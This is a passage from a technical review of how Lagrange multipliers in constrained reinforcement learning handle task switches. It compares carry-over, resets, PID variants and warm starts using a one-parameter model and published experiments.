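Setting K_P to 1 cuts the gross violation from about 76 to 46. At a K_P of about 5.3, the oscillation is gone and the gross violation has fallen to 30. Raising K_P further only spreads the same 30 units over more time. At K_P = 20, cost never rises more than 0.13 above the limit, but after its peak the excess takes about 140 updates to halve. The last two rows show that going below 30 requires a larger K_I or a better starting value.

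Noise also limits how large K_P can be. At K_P = 20, an error of 0.5 in the measured cost moves λ by 10, more than twice its correct value of 4. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason. But smoothing weakens damping, as cost averaging did in Baelde's agent.

The derivative term does less in this model. While cost is rising, it slows the policy by a factor of 1 + ηK_D. With K_P = 1, a K_D of 50 lowers the highest excess from 0.63 to 0.55, but cost takes 116 updates instead of 105 to return to the limit, and the gross violation stays at about 46.

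The proportional term helps more when a switch raises cost immediately but leaves λ* unchanged. In the earlier example, λ was already 4 on the task with m = 5, but the policy's cost began one unit above the limit. With K_P = 1, λ rises to 5 at the first measurement, and gross violation falls from about 64 to 32. With K_P = 5.3, it falls to about 12. Gross violation has no floor here because the net violation is zero. PID control should therefore work better after a change in dynamics that disturbs the policy than after a change in reward that raises λ*.

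Setting K_P = 1 also helps in the reverse switch, from m = 5 to m = 2. Cost drops to 0.63 below the limit instead of 0.76, so the agent gives up less reward. The later violation burst shrinks from about 25 to 15.

All these figures assume a constant policy step size. PPO-Lag's division by 1 + λ lowers the damping ratio at K_P = 1 from 0.32 to about 0.14 near λ = 4. Gains that suit a task with a low λ* may therefore cause oscillation on a task with a high λ*.

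In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) lowered the policy's learning rate as λ grew. They first trained a simulated car at two fixed multipliers. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5. Their analysis explains this by the gradient of the penalised objective, which can change more sharply when λ is large, so a long step is more likely to overshoot. They therefore set the policy's learning rate to H₁/(λ + H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are constants that the designer chooses, or to a similar expression with a squared denominator. They updated λ by PID control.

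On four tasks with a limit of 10, this matched or beat the best of four constant learning rates. It was also less sensitive to tuning. When Chen and colleagues scaled H₁ and the constant rate over a twentyfold range on one task, the standard deviation of average return across the eight settings was about 41 for the constant rate and 15 or 16 for the adaptive rules. Average cost was no better with the adaptive rules, at 11.0 and 9.9 compared with 9.0 for the constant rate.

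Such a rule addresses unstable policy learning, but it cannot reduce the net violation after a switch. With H₂ = 3, the value Chen and colleagues used, the switch from λ = 1 to λ = 4 would cut the policy's learning rate by 43% and, in the model, reduce the damping ratio by about a quarter. They also prove that cost meets the limit on average over a long run, but this does not bound gross violation.

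### Wind-up when the agent cannot meet the limit

The running sum can cause trouble long after the errors that built it up. Suppose the agent enters a task on which the lowest cost it can reach is 0.5 above the limit, perhaps because a hazard blocks every route. Even at that cost, with K_I = 0.1, λ rises by 0.05 per update, although a higher penalty cannot reduce the cost further. After 1,000 updates, λ has risen from 4 to 54. Engineers call this integral wind-up. Dividing by 1 + λ now gives reward a weight of less than 2% in the policy update, so the agent has almost stopped learning from it.

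Suppose the task then switches to the one with m = 2, where λ* and the limit are both 1. If cost cannot be negative, the agent can stay at most one unit under the limit, so λ falls by at most 0.1 per update. The agent stays at zero cost until λ reaches 2, which takes about 520 updates. Until then its return is −2, compared with the −0.5 that the limit allows. Setting K_P to 1 shortens the wait by only about 10 updates. λ then keeps falling and reaches zero before cost has risen back to the limit, so the agent still has the burst of about 25 units that follows a reset to zero.

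The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues does not prevent this, because line 3 bounds the running sum only from below. An upper bound on λ, such as the optional one in OmniSafe, would help. With a bound of 10, the wait at zero cost would be 80 updates instead of 520. The designer has to apply the bound to the running sum as well, or the sum will keep growing after λ reaches the bound. The bound also has to be above the λ* of every later task.

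In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) noticed a milder form of the problem within single tasks, where the integral term rose rapidly if the limit was tight and the initial policy unsafe. They had also tried ordinary PID control and still saw oscillations. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I), where w is between 0 and 1, so that older violations count for less. But if cost settles, I settles at Δ, and λ becomes (K_P + K_I)Δ. A positive λ then requires a positive Δ, so on any task that needs a penalty the agent would settle above the limit.

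Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, deal with wind-up in the other direction. If the agent stays below the limit for a long time, an unprojected sum becomes ever more negative and would take just as long to recover. Their rule for inequality limits keeps an internal memory ξ and sets

λ = max(0, ξ + k_p Δ)

ξ′ = k_i(λ − ξ)

where k_p and k_i are constant gains. While λ is positive, λ − ξ equals k_p Δ, so ξ adds up violations like an ordinary integral term. When the maximum holds λ at zero, ξ decays to zero instead of becoming negative. The lower projection in line 3 serves much the same purpose. Neither rule stops the memory from growing when the limit is out of reach, and Centorrino and colleagues assume throughout that the problem has a solution.

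Their main contribution is a theory of what each term does. They prove that proportional control is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on violations, which Platt and Barr used to remedy weak damping. They also analyse the derivative term for equality constraints, which require an exact value. A larger derivative gain makes it harder for the solution to move in a direction that changes the constraint's value, and in the limit the solution can move only along the constraint.

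They also prove that, for convex problems, the method converges to the points that satisfy the optimality conditions. If the objective is strongly convex and the constraints are linear, the distance to the solution shrinks exponentially. The one-parameter model meets these stronger conditions, so the influence of an old task fades at a steady rate after a switch. A neural-network policy generally doesn't meet them. Centorrino and colleagues tested the method on nonlinear optimisation, a multi-period game and a control problem, but not on reinforcement learning.

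In this rule the effective integral gain is k_i k_p, so doubling k_p with k_i fixed halves the net violation and adds damping. The floor remains, since raising K_I and K_P together in Stooke and colleagues' rule would have the same effect.

### Estimating the disturbance

The ADRC multiplier of Zhang and colleagues treats the rate at which cost speeds up or slows down as the combined effect of λ and an unknown disturbance f. A component called an observer compares the actual change in cost with the change expected from λ, and attributes the difference to f. Its estimate f̂ follows

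f̂′ = ω_o(f − f̂)

so if f jumps to a new value, f̂ covers about 63% of the distance in a time of 1/ω_o. The controller adds f̂ to λ.

The second component is a temporary limit, r(t). It starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d, at a speed set by a constant c_r. The controller penalises cost above r instead of cost above d, which avoids an abrupt penalty when the initial policy is far from safe.

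Written out, the rule is PID control of the gap between cost and r, plus a small correction for the curvature of r. All three gains increase with ω_o, and the integral gain is ω_o k_ap, where k_ap is the controller's own proportional gain. Once r has settled at d, a lasting increase in λ must again come from the integral term. In the one-parameter model, the floor on net violation therefore still applies, with ω_o k_ap in place of K_I. The observer gets information about the new task only from the cost.

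In their experiments, ADRC usually reduced violations. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the share of training spent in violation was 81% for the basic update, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With TRPO, a related algorithm, the shares were 64%, 49% and 34%. The improvement was much smaller for two algorithms that learn from stored past experience. With one of them, TD3, the shares on RacecarGoal were 75%, 73% and 71%.

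An ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal is more relevant to task switches. The full method violated the constraint for 33% of training, compared with 54% without the observer gain, 65% without the temporary limit, and 79% for PID. Much of the benefit on this task therefore came from the temporary limit, which starts when training begins and has normally reached d before a later switch. To use it again, the program would need to detect the switch and restart r, which would permit some violation. If cost is steady at 10 above d when r restarts, and c_r is 0.1 per update, an agent that followed r perfectly would still accumulate 200 units of excess cost.

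The method's main selling point is that nobody has to tune ω_o for each task, because Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum value for it and estimate that value during training. However, other gains still affect the violation rate. On RacecarGoal, reducing k_ap from 1 to 0.01 lowered it from 70% to 20%, although every value they tried beat PID. Their stability analysis also assumes that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate. This fits gradual drift in the policy better than a sudden change of task, which would require a very large bound.

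### A multiplier with no running sum

Yu and colleagues remove the running sum, and with it the dual step size. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), solves for a new λ after each batch of experience. The ordinary Lagrangian is unsuitable for this. With the policy fixed, it is a straight line in λ, so the best λ is zero whenever cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value whenever cost is above it. SDLA adds curvature to the objective so that λ changes smoothly. When the solution lies between zero and the upper bound, it satisfies

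λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where c is the batch's mean cost, β sets the strength of the response, and m(λ) is another average of cost that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. A simple numerical search finds λ, which Yu and colleagues cap at 10.

If every episode in the batch has the same cost, m equals c and the rule becomes λ = β(2c − d). The penalty then starts when the cost exceeds half the limit, so the rule behaves like a proportional controller with a safety margin. No multiplier is left over from the previous task, and wind-up cannot occur.

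On two simulated walking tasks with a cost limit of 25, SDLA was in violation for 7% of training updates on Ant and 13% on Walker2d, compared with 39% and 42% for PPO-Lag. SDLA's λ moved about ten times as far per update on average as PPO-Lag's, so steadier cost did not require a steadier multiplier. The early penalty explains part of the reduction in violations. A variant of SDLA that always started penalising at half the limit, without adjusting to the batch's mean cost, was in violation for 25% of updates on Ant. On *HASARD*, SDLA was the only method compared whose final mean cost met the limit in all 18 settings. It was sometimes far below the limit, as on one task where its cost was 12.8 and the limit was 50.

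Without a running sum, however, nothing pushes cost exactly to the limit. In the one-parameter model with d = 1 and equal episode costs, SDLA's λ at the limit is β, so the agent settles at the limit only if β equals λ*. Suppose β is 1, which equals λ* for the task with m = 2. After the switch to m = 5, cost rises to 2, twice the limit, and stays there for as long as the task lasts. The basic update would eventually have corrected this.

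If β is 4 instead, the agent settles at a cost of 0.67 on the first task, with a return of about −0.89 rather than −0.5. After the switch, its cost rises to 1 without exceeding the limit. A β chosen for the most demanding task can therefore prevent the burst entirely, but it lowers reward on easier tasks. The designer also has to know roughly how high λ* will go.

The theory in the SDLA paper has the same dependence. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the constrained optimum if β equals λ* divided by the weighted cost m at that optimum, so this value changes with λ*. Their convergence proof also requires β to be small enough that the policy and multiplier do not respond too strongly to each other. A task with a high λ* may need a β too large for the convergence proof to apply.

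## Carry the multiplier over or reset it

If a controller updates λ from a running sum, the net violation after a switch depends on λ's starting value for the new task. Changing that value takes one line of code. At the switch, the program can carry λ over unchanged or reset it to its initial value. That initial value is typically zero, according to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning.

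### The case for each choice

Carrying the multiplier over does not require knowing when the task changes. It also works well when successive tasks are similar. If λ* goes from 5.5 to 6, a carried multiplier has to rise by 0.5 and one reset to zero has to rise by 6, so the reset causes twelve times the net violation. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point that when constraints drift slowly, the best multiplier for one round is a good starting value for the next.

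The argument for resetting the multiplier is that its old value may have nothing to do with the new task. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, found that a leftover multiplier did harm even within a single task. They trained image classifiers under a limit on the share of the network that could stay active. Early violations made the multiplier large, and it kept shrinking one network well after the network had met the limit, lowering its training accuracy.

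A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a high multiplier can also limit what it learns. The agent avoids risky states and may never observe the new task's rewards there. The one-parameter model omits this effect because its policy updates always use the true slope of the return. The reward lost by keeping an old multiplier could therefore be larger than in the model.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found a mismatch between multipliers even when the task stayed the same. They trained agents on recorded data and then continued the training in the live environment with a different algorithm. On a simulated task called BallCircle, the first algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, and the second needed only about 0.65. Their cost limit was 20, so under the basic update even an agent with no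 cost would lower λ by only 20α per update. With α = 0.035, the descent would take more than 2,100 updates, but their whole online run on this task lasted only 500.

They also compared starting the basic update at zero with starting it at a good value they had found by trial (0.65 on BallCircle). Starting at zero led to significant violations and slower convergence. So a well-chosen start worked better than zero on their tasks, but this is not evidence for carrying the multiplier over, which would have meant starting at 1,500.

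### What a reset costs and what it buys

Suppose the agent has settled on the old task, so that λ equals λ*_old and cost is at the limit when the switch comes. The identity for net violation then gives

carry-over: (λ*_new − λ*_old)/α

reset to zero: λ*_new/α

Resetting the multiplier adds λ*_old/α to the net violation, an amount that is never negative. For the switch from m = 2 to m = 5 with α = 0.1, it raises the net violation from 30 to 40 and the gross violation from 76 to 101. The documentation of Cooper, a library for constrained optimisation in deep learning, describes the same pattern for any run that starts within its constraints. The multipliers stay at zero, but improving the objective may then cause violations.

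A reset does more harm when the switch itself pushes the agent over the limit. In the earlier example of a change in dynamics, λ was already at its correct value of 4, and cost began one unit above the limit. Carrying λ over led to a gross violation of about 64. Resetting it would remove the penalty while cost was already too high, so cost would first climb to 1.33 above the limit, and the gross violation would be about 121.

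Resetting the multiplier can be better when the switch lowers λ*. In the earlier switch from m = 5 to m = 2 with α = 0.1, carrying it over only delayed the burst of violations that follows a reset, and the agent lost about 65 units of return in the meantime. A reset would have avoided that loss without adding any violation.

The two bursts are the same size whenever λ*_old is at least (1 + 1/q) times λ*_new, where q is again the ratio of one swing's area to the previous one's, as long as cost can fall freely below the limit. That factor is about 2.7 at α = 0.1 and 7.1 at α = 0.01. Below it, carry-over leads to the smaller burst. At α = 0.01, for instance, the switch to m = 2 produces a gross violation of 119 with a reset. With carry-over, cost reaches zero, one unit below the limit, and can fall no further. The later violations then add up to only about 36, but the agent first loses about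 470 units of return. (The earlier figure of 58 for this case let cost fall below zero.)

So if the policy starts at the limit, resetting the multiplier in this model never reduces gross violation and often increases it. The main benefit is higher reward, which can make a reset well worthwhile, especially after the kind of wind-up described earlier.

### Partial resets

The program can also use a rule between carrying the multiplier over and resetting it. The table compares five rules in the one-parameter model, with η = 0.01 and α = 0.1. The last column gives the return lost before cost first rises back to the limit, relative to the best return the limit allows.

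| Rule | Gross violation, m = 2 to 5 | Gross violation, m = 5 to 2 | Return lost, m = 5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 76 | 25 | 65 |
| Halve λ at the switch | 89 | 15 | 18 |
| Reset to zero | 101 | 25 | 0 |
| Carry-over with a floor of 1 | 76 | 0 | 124 |
| Reset only if cost falls below the limit | 76 | 25 | about 0 |

When λ* falls, halving λ works better than carrying it over or resetting it, because halving happens to bring λ from 4 to 2, much closer to the correct value of 1. When λ* rises, halving lowers a multiplier that was already too low.

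Some algorithms let λ decay all the time, so that nobody has to detect the switch. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) does this by adding (κ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, where κ is a constant. In terms of cost, the update becomes

λ ← (1 − ακ)λ + α(J_C − d)

and the algorithm then clips λ between zero and an upper bound. The decay keeps λ stable when some episodes leave no policy any room to spare under the constraint, in which case λ* may have no finite bound. However, the decay never stops, so λ can stay positive only if cost stays above the limit by κλ. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, λ would halve in about 140 updates if cost were at the limit. On the task with m = 5, cost would settle 0.19 above the limit, and 400 updates of that add up to as much violation as the entire burst after a switch with carry-over.

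A floor replaces the zero in the projection with a positive number, which in the table is the lower of the two optimal multipliers. After the switch to m = 2, λ falls from 4 to 1 in 55 updates and stops there, while cost is still well below the limit. Cost then rises to the limit without crossing it, but so slowly that the agent loses almost twice as much reward as with carry-over. If a later task had a λ* of 0.4, the same floor would keep its cost 0.6 below the limit permanently.

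The last row adapts the dual restart of Gallego-Posada and colleagues, which sets λ to zero whenever the constraint holds. Their Lagrangian adds λ times the violation to a loss, and λ is trained to maximise the total. With the network fixed and the constraint satisfied, the maximising λ is zero, which gives the rule some theoretical justification. On a small digit classifier with a limit of 30% on active parts, restarts stopped the network from shrinking too much and let training return to improving accuracy sooner. Gallego-Posada and colleagues warn that restarts may lead to slight violations, though their networks stayed below or close to their limits.

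This rule fails badly when applied at every update in the one-parameter model. Each time cost dips below the limit, λ drops to zero, the agent exceeds the limit again, and λ has to grow from zero. On the task with m = 5, this cycle repeats about every 101 updates, with 64 units of violation each time. The classifiers may have avoided it because a pruned network gains little from reactivating its parts, whereas an agent at its limit can usually gain from taking more risk.

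Using the rule once per switch avoids the cycle. After the switch, the program checks whether cost rises or falls, then keeps λ if it rises and resets λ if it falls. This requires a signal that a switch has occurred and enough episodes to distinguish a real fall from noise. The rule can also reset λ when a higher value is needed. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 2 bumps per shift and gets better brakes, which halve the bumps at every speed. Its cost drops to 1, so the program resets λ. But each permitted bump now allows twice as much extra speed, and λ* has risen from 8 to 12.

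### SA-PD resets after detecting a change

Liu and colleagues automate the reset in SA-PD (structure-adaptive primal-dual), an algorithm for online convex optimisation. In each round, the learner makes a decision x, such as how much electricity to allocate to each of 20 customers. It then sees the whole loss function and the whole constraint function g for that round, both of which must be convex. A decision is permitted if g(x) ≤ 0. The safety measure is gross violation, the sum of the positive values of g.

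Because the learner sees all of g, it can compute the largest change in the constraint at any possible decision:

Δ = max over x of |g_new(x) − g_old(x)|

SA-PD signals a switch when Δ exceeds three times its average over the last 100 rounds, plus a tiny constant. While the constraint stays the same, Δ is exactly zero, so there are no false alarms, and the program notices a real switch one round late. It then sets λ to zero. (A separate module stores multipliers for constraints that repeat in a cycle.)

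For K switches in T rounds, Liu and colleagues give a bound on gross violation of order √(KT), so four times as many switches double the bound. The proof treats each stretch between switches as a new problem that starts from λ = 0. A stretch of L rounds contributes violation of order √L, and the total is largest when the stretches are equally long. The result limits the violation when λ is reset, but doesn't show whether carrying it over would do worse. The √L rate is also open to doubt. The proof takes it from earlier work, but according to the paper, earlier methods reach that rate only with a dual step size larger than order T^(−1/4), and SA-PD allows nothing larger than that order.

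Liu and colleagues also claim a matching lower bound, meaning that no algorithm can do better than √(KT) in the worst case, but their example does not prove it. The decision is a number x between −1 and 1. In half of the stretches, the loss is x and the constraint is x ≤ ½. In the others, the loss is −x and the constraint is x ≥ −½. An algorithm that always plays x = 0 never violates either constraint, and if the two kinds of stretch are equally common, it also does as well as the best fixed decision. The bound may hold for some other example, but for now it lacks a proof.

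They argue for resetting because a multiplier carried over from the old constraint causes persistent violation after a switch. Their example is a network link that gains capacity in an upgrade. The old multiplier still penalizes traffic as if the link were congested, so the agent throttles it unnecessarily. This loses reward but keeps the link within its capacity. They also say that resetting stops violation from growing in proportion to the old multiplier, but the identity gives the opposite relation, since a larger multiplier at the switch means less net violation on the new task. An old multiplier can be too low, but resetting it to zero lowers it further.

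SA-PD also limits its dual step size to

s/(2(δ + ε))

where δ is the largest Δ in the last 100 rounds, ε is a tiny constant, and s is the margin by which some single decision satisfies every constraint. A jump in the constraint therefore makes λ move more slowly for the next 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues intend this to prevent overshooting, but straight after a reset it slows the climb from zero. On the task with m = 5, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.05 for the whole recovery would raise the net violation from 40 to 80. Their experiments with abrupt switches probably reveal little about this effect. With the margins and jumps they report, the formula gives about 0.1, which is also T^(−1/4) for their 10,000 rounds.

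The experiments nevertheless favour the reset. In one, the budget fell by half for 80 rounds at each of 20 points. SA-PD accumulated 123 units of violation, compared with 340 for a primal-dual method with a fixed step size, but its loss was about 8% higher. Without the reset, SA-PD's violation rose by 38%, to roughly 170, so most of its improvement over the fixed-step method must have come from something else. The 38% increase still contradicts the one-parameter model, in which a reset should not help. Perhaps 80 rounds were too few for λ to settle, in which case the identity does not determine the total, but the published totals do not show when the extra violation occurred. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the resets, which also contradicts the model, where resets save reward.

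The advantage was smaller on transformer data with eight simulated maintenance windows, where SA-PD's violation was 163, compared with 178 for the fixed-step method. The detector fired eight times, although by the published rule it should also have fired at the end of each window, when capacity returned. On the same data, raising the dual step size instead of resetting λ reportedly lowered the loss but led to much higher peak violations. The paper gives no figures for this.

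A reinforcement learning agent cannot run SA-PD's test, because it learns only the cost of the policies it has tried. A change in the cost limit is an exception, because the limit d is known and Δ is the size of the change. Even with full information, the test would not detect a new reward, because the constraint stays the same. After the switch from m = 2 to m = 5, Δ would therefore be zero and SA-PD would carry λ over, which is the better choice in that case.

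Watching for jumps in measured cost instead would cause false resets, because measured cost is noisy. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the difference between successive measurements exceeds three times its average size in about 1.7% of updates, so the same threshold would trigger a false reset about every 60 updates. With α = 0.1 and a λ* of 4, λ would need 40 units of net violation to recover from each false reset, and the next would often happen before it had recovered.

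### What else to keep or clear

Under PID control, the program recomputes λ from the running sum I after every measurement, so setting λ to zero has no effect beyond the next measurement unless the program also clears I. Likewise, carrying λ over means keeping I. To start near a chosen value λ₀, the program has to set I to λ₀/K_I.

The derivative term compares the new cost with the previous one. Clearing the previous cost to zero would make an unchanged cost look like a sudden rise. With K_D = 0.5, a delivery robot that makes its usual 4 bumps in the first shift after the switch would get 2 extra units of λ even though its cost had not changed. Keeping the old value lets λ rise at once if the switch raises cost. If the cost function has changed, though, the two numbers may not be comparable, and it is safer to start the comparison from the first measurement on the new task.

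Some controllers also adjust their own gains. In the one Chen, Wei and colleagues designed, K_P and K_I grow while recent cost is above the limit and shrink while it is below, staying between a tenth and ten times their initial values. K_D can only grow. After a long period below the limit, K_I may be at its minimum, and each unit of violation on the next task would at first raise λ only a tenth as much as it would with the initial K_I. Resetting λ but not the gains would make this worse, because λ would have further to rise.

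If Adam updates the multiplier, resetting only λ leaves Adam's two running averages unchanged, so the late reactions and mis-sized steps described earlier persist. Clearing both averages and Adam's step count makes the first step equal to the learning rate, however large the violation is.

Finally, the cost measurement may include episodes from before the switch. OmniSafe takes J_C from its training log, which averages over a window whose length the user sets. Suppose the window holds 100 episodes, each update adds 20, and a switch raises the cost from 25, which is the limit, to 45. The measured cost would be 29 at the first update and would not reach 45 until the fifth. Emptying the window at the switch removes this delay, but the first few measurements then average fewer episodes and are noisier.

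Common libraries leave these decisions to whoever writes the training script. OmniSafe creates PPO-Lag's multiplier when it creates the agent. An agent that continues on a new task therefore carries over λ and the optimiser's averages, while a script that builds a new agent for each task resets both. The settings listed on OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page include neither a floor nor a reset at a task switch. The example in SafePO's documentation also creates the multiplier once, with an initial value of 0.001. Cooper, whose developers include Gallego-Posada and Ramirez, offers their dual restarts as an option, but an older version of its *Constrained Optimizer* page shows the option switched off by default. Two experiments described as "PPO-Lag on a sequence of tasks" may therefore differ in whether they reset the multiplier, even if nobody made that choice deliberately.

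## Set the multiplier for each task in advance

A warm start sets the multiplier to an estimate of the new task's λ*, so the net violation depends only on the error in that estimate. Carrying the multiplier over or resetting it does not take the new task into account. In the one-parameter model with α = 0.1, carrying λ over from m = 2 to m = 5 led to a gross violation of 76. Starting λ at 3.5 instead of 1 would reduce this to about 13, and starting it at λ* = 4 would keep the agent at its limit, with no burst.

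An estimate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. If cost starts at the limit, each unit by which λ is too low adds about 25 units of gross violation. Each unit by which it is too high adds about 15, and these come later, after a cautious period that costs some return. With α = 0.01 the figures are about 119 and 19. A designer who is unsure of λ* and cares mainly about violations should therefore guess high. If the next task comes at random from a known collection, the starting value with the lowest expected gross violation is roughly the 62nd percentile of the collection's optimal multipliers for α = 0.1, and the 86th for α = 0.01. (These figures ignore the projection.)

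### Store a multiplier for each task

If tasks recur, the program can save λ (or the running sum, with PID control) for the old task at each switch and load the value saved for the new one. Suppose m = 2 and m = 5 alternate and the agent settles each time. With carry-over and α = 0.1, each cycle through the two tasks produces 76 + 25 = 101 units of gross violation. With exact per-task multipliers, only the first visits produce bursts of violation.

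The saved value may be wrong if the task ends while λ is still oscillating. If the phase with m = 5 ended after 101 updates, λ would be at its peak of 5.8, and restoring that value on the next visit would cause a gross violation of about 28. Saving an average of λ is safer, and over the first full oscillation, about 200 updates, that average is 3.9.

The SA-PD algorithm of Liu and colleagues, which resets λ after a jump in the constraint, has a separate module for constraints that repeat every P rounds. It finds P by comparing recent changes in the constraint with earlier ones. On hourly electricity data, it identified the 24-hour cycle after 72 rounds. The program records λ at each position in the cycle and averages the values for each position over all past cycles. At the start of a new cycle it sets

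λ ← (1 − ρ)λ + ρλ̄

where λ̄ is the stored average for the position about to begin. The mixing coefficient ρ lies between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose an agent leaves the task with m = 2 at λ = 1, and the stored value for m = 5 is 4. With ρ = 0.5, λ becomes 2.5. The net violation falls from 30 to 15 and the gross violation from 76 to 38. With ρ = 1 there would be no burst, but λ would start with the full error, if any, in the stored value.

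SA-PD's own profile would not contain that 4, because it stores λ by position in the cycle, and λ was still 1 at the first position of the m = 5 phase on every earlier visit. Mixing 1 with 1 gives 1, so the burst returns. Once λ follows the same path in every cycle, the stored average matches the current value and the correction has almost no effect. This also applies to another version in the paper, which pulls λ towards the profile at every round. The paper describes the profile as raising λ before a tight phase begins, but the published rule uses values from at most one round ahead. To prevent the burst, it would have to use the value λ reached later in the phase. If the constraint changes abruptly, SA-PD's reset would set λ to zero at the switch anyway.

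For a fixed cycle length, their bound on violation grows in proportion to the number of cycles, so it does not rule out a burst in every cycle. Still, SA-PD did well in their experiments. With a budget that rose and fell smoothly every 200 rounds, its violation was 105, compared with 343 for the fixed-step method, though its loss was about 4% higher. On the electricity data, the violations were 77 for SA-PD and 163 for the fixed-step method. The profile may have helped by averaging out noise in λ. But in the ablation, all three of SA-PD's mechanisms contributed when the constraint was periodic, so the profile's own contribution is unknown.

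Restoring a multiplier can also fail because the policy has changed in the meantime. If the agent has forgotten how to do the old task safely, its cost starts above the limit even if λ is correct.

The agent may also have become more skilled, which changes how much reward it gains from each unit of cost. Suppose the delivery robot learns on another task to steer so well that it bumps into things half as often at every speed. Under its old limit of 4 bumps, the right penalty is now 4, but the stored one is 6. The robot would make 3.5 bumps and 55.5 deliveries per shift when it could make 4 bumps and 58 deliveries. Under a limit of 2 bumps, the right penalty is now 12, but the stored one is 8, so the robot would make 3 bumps. Storing the policy along with λ would keep the two consistent, but the robot would lose its new skill whenever the old task returned, so it makes more sense to treat the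 stored λ as a first estimate and keep updating it.

### Estimate the multiplier from old policies

A new task has no stored multiplier. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates one from how policies from earlier tasks would perform on the new task. Successor features make it possible to work out their performance without running those policies again.

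The method describes each step of a task by a list of features. For the delivery robot, these might be parcels delivered, bumps into people and bumps into furniture. Every task's reward and cost are weighted sums of the same features. A policy's successor features are the expected future totals of each feature, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying these totals by a task's reward weights and adding the results gives the policy's expected return on that task, and doing the same with the task's cost weights gives its expected cost. If a new task counts only bumps into people as a cost, the program can change the cost weights and immediately score every old policy on the new task.

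It then finds λ by a calculation that needs no further experience. Feng and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum on a safety score, but in terms of cost the steps are:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Find the old policy with the highest return minus λ times its excess over the cost limit.
3. Raise λ if that policy's cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller changes to λ.

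Suppose three old policies would make 2, 6 and 10 bumps on the new task, with 28, 52 and 60 deliveries, and the limit is 4 bumps. At λ = 0 the 10-bump policy scores highest, so λ rises. Above λ = 2 the 6-bump policy scores highest, and λ keeps rising. Above λ = 6 the 2-bump policy scores highest, and λ starts to fall. The estimate therefore settles at 6, which is also the delivery robot's true λ*.

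The estimate's accuracy depends on the collection of old policies. Without the 6-bump policy, λ would settle at 4, and a robot that adapted fully to that penalty would make 6 bumps. If every old policy exceeded the limit, λ would increase without bound. Feng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that some random mixture of the old policies meets the constraint. They prove that the calculation converges to the best multiplier for such mixtures, which may differ from the true λ*.

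They also assume that the dynamics stay the same, so their method covers changes in reward, cost function or cost limit, but not changes in dynamics such as worn brakes. If the agent doesn't know the new reward and cost weights, it has to learn them from experience, and until then its estimate of λ may be poor.

To act, the agent scores each possible action under every old policy, using the estimated λ, and takes the action with the highest score. Feng and colleagues bound the gap between this agent's penalised value (return with λ times the constraint margin included) and the best achievable. The bound grows with the error in λ, but it doesn't cap how far the agent exceeds the cost limit.

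The tests used sequences of tasks in a grid of four rooms, a simulated two-joint arm and a robot navigation task. The method generally had the fewest failures among those that transferred knowledge between tasks. In the four-room grid, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The best multiplier depends on the agent's current state, so the program re-estimated λ during each episode. Doing so less often led to more failures, though still fewer than with either fixed value. These results show that estimating λ works better than fixing it at a poor value. The comparison of ways to choose λ did not include carrying over the previous task's multiplier and updating it from measured costs, so we still don't know whether the estimate would prevent violations that carry-over allows.

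### Make behaviour respond to λ immediately

Even with a correct λ, an ordinary policy needs many training steps to adapt to it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) describes this problem for an agent that learns the combined value of reward and penalised cost. After a large change in λ, the agent has to relearn all its value estimates. The paper's alternative, SafeDSR, uses successor features to predict reward and cost separately and applies λ only when it chooses an action, so a change in λ can alter the next action.

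If the cost function changes, SafeDSR can adapt by refitting only the weights that turn features into cost. Girstl and colleagues report that it adapts within a few interactions in a simple two-dimensional navigation task. But its predictions of future cost still describe the behaviour it followed before the change, so it may have to update them too. SafeDSR also updates λ after each episode by the usual rule, so λ still lags behind the change.

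In the one-parameter model, an immediate response removes the oscillation but makes the start of the burst worse. Suppose the policy always makes the best choice for the current λ, so that cost equals m − λ. At the switch from m = 2 to m = 5 with λ = 1, cost jumps to 4, which is 3 above the limit, whereas the ordinary policy peaked at 0.76 above it. With α = 0.1, the excess then shrinks by 10% per update and adds up to 30, less than half of the 76 that the ordinary policy accumulated, but much of it occurs in the first few updates. A good starting value of λ therefore matters even more for an agent that responds quickly. Starting at λ = 4 would put its cost at the limit from the first update.

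*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes λ an input to the policy. During training, the program samples many combinations of state and λ, and the agent learns the best behaviour for each. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed, and λ starts at zero. Once the agent has acted for a set number of steps, the program adjusts λ according to how well the agent met its requirements, which changes the agent's behaviour.

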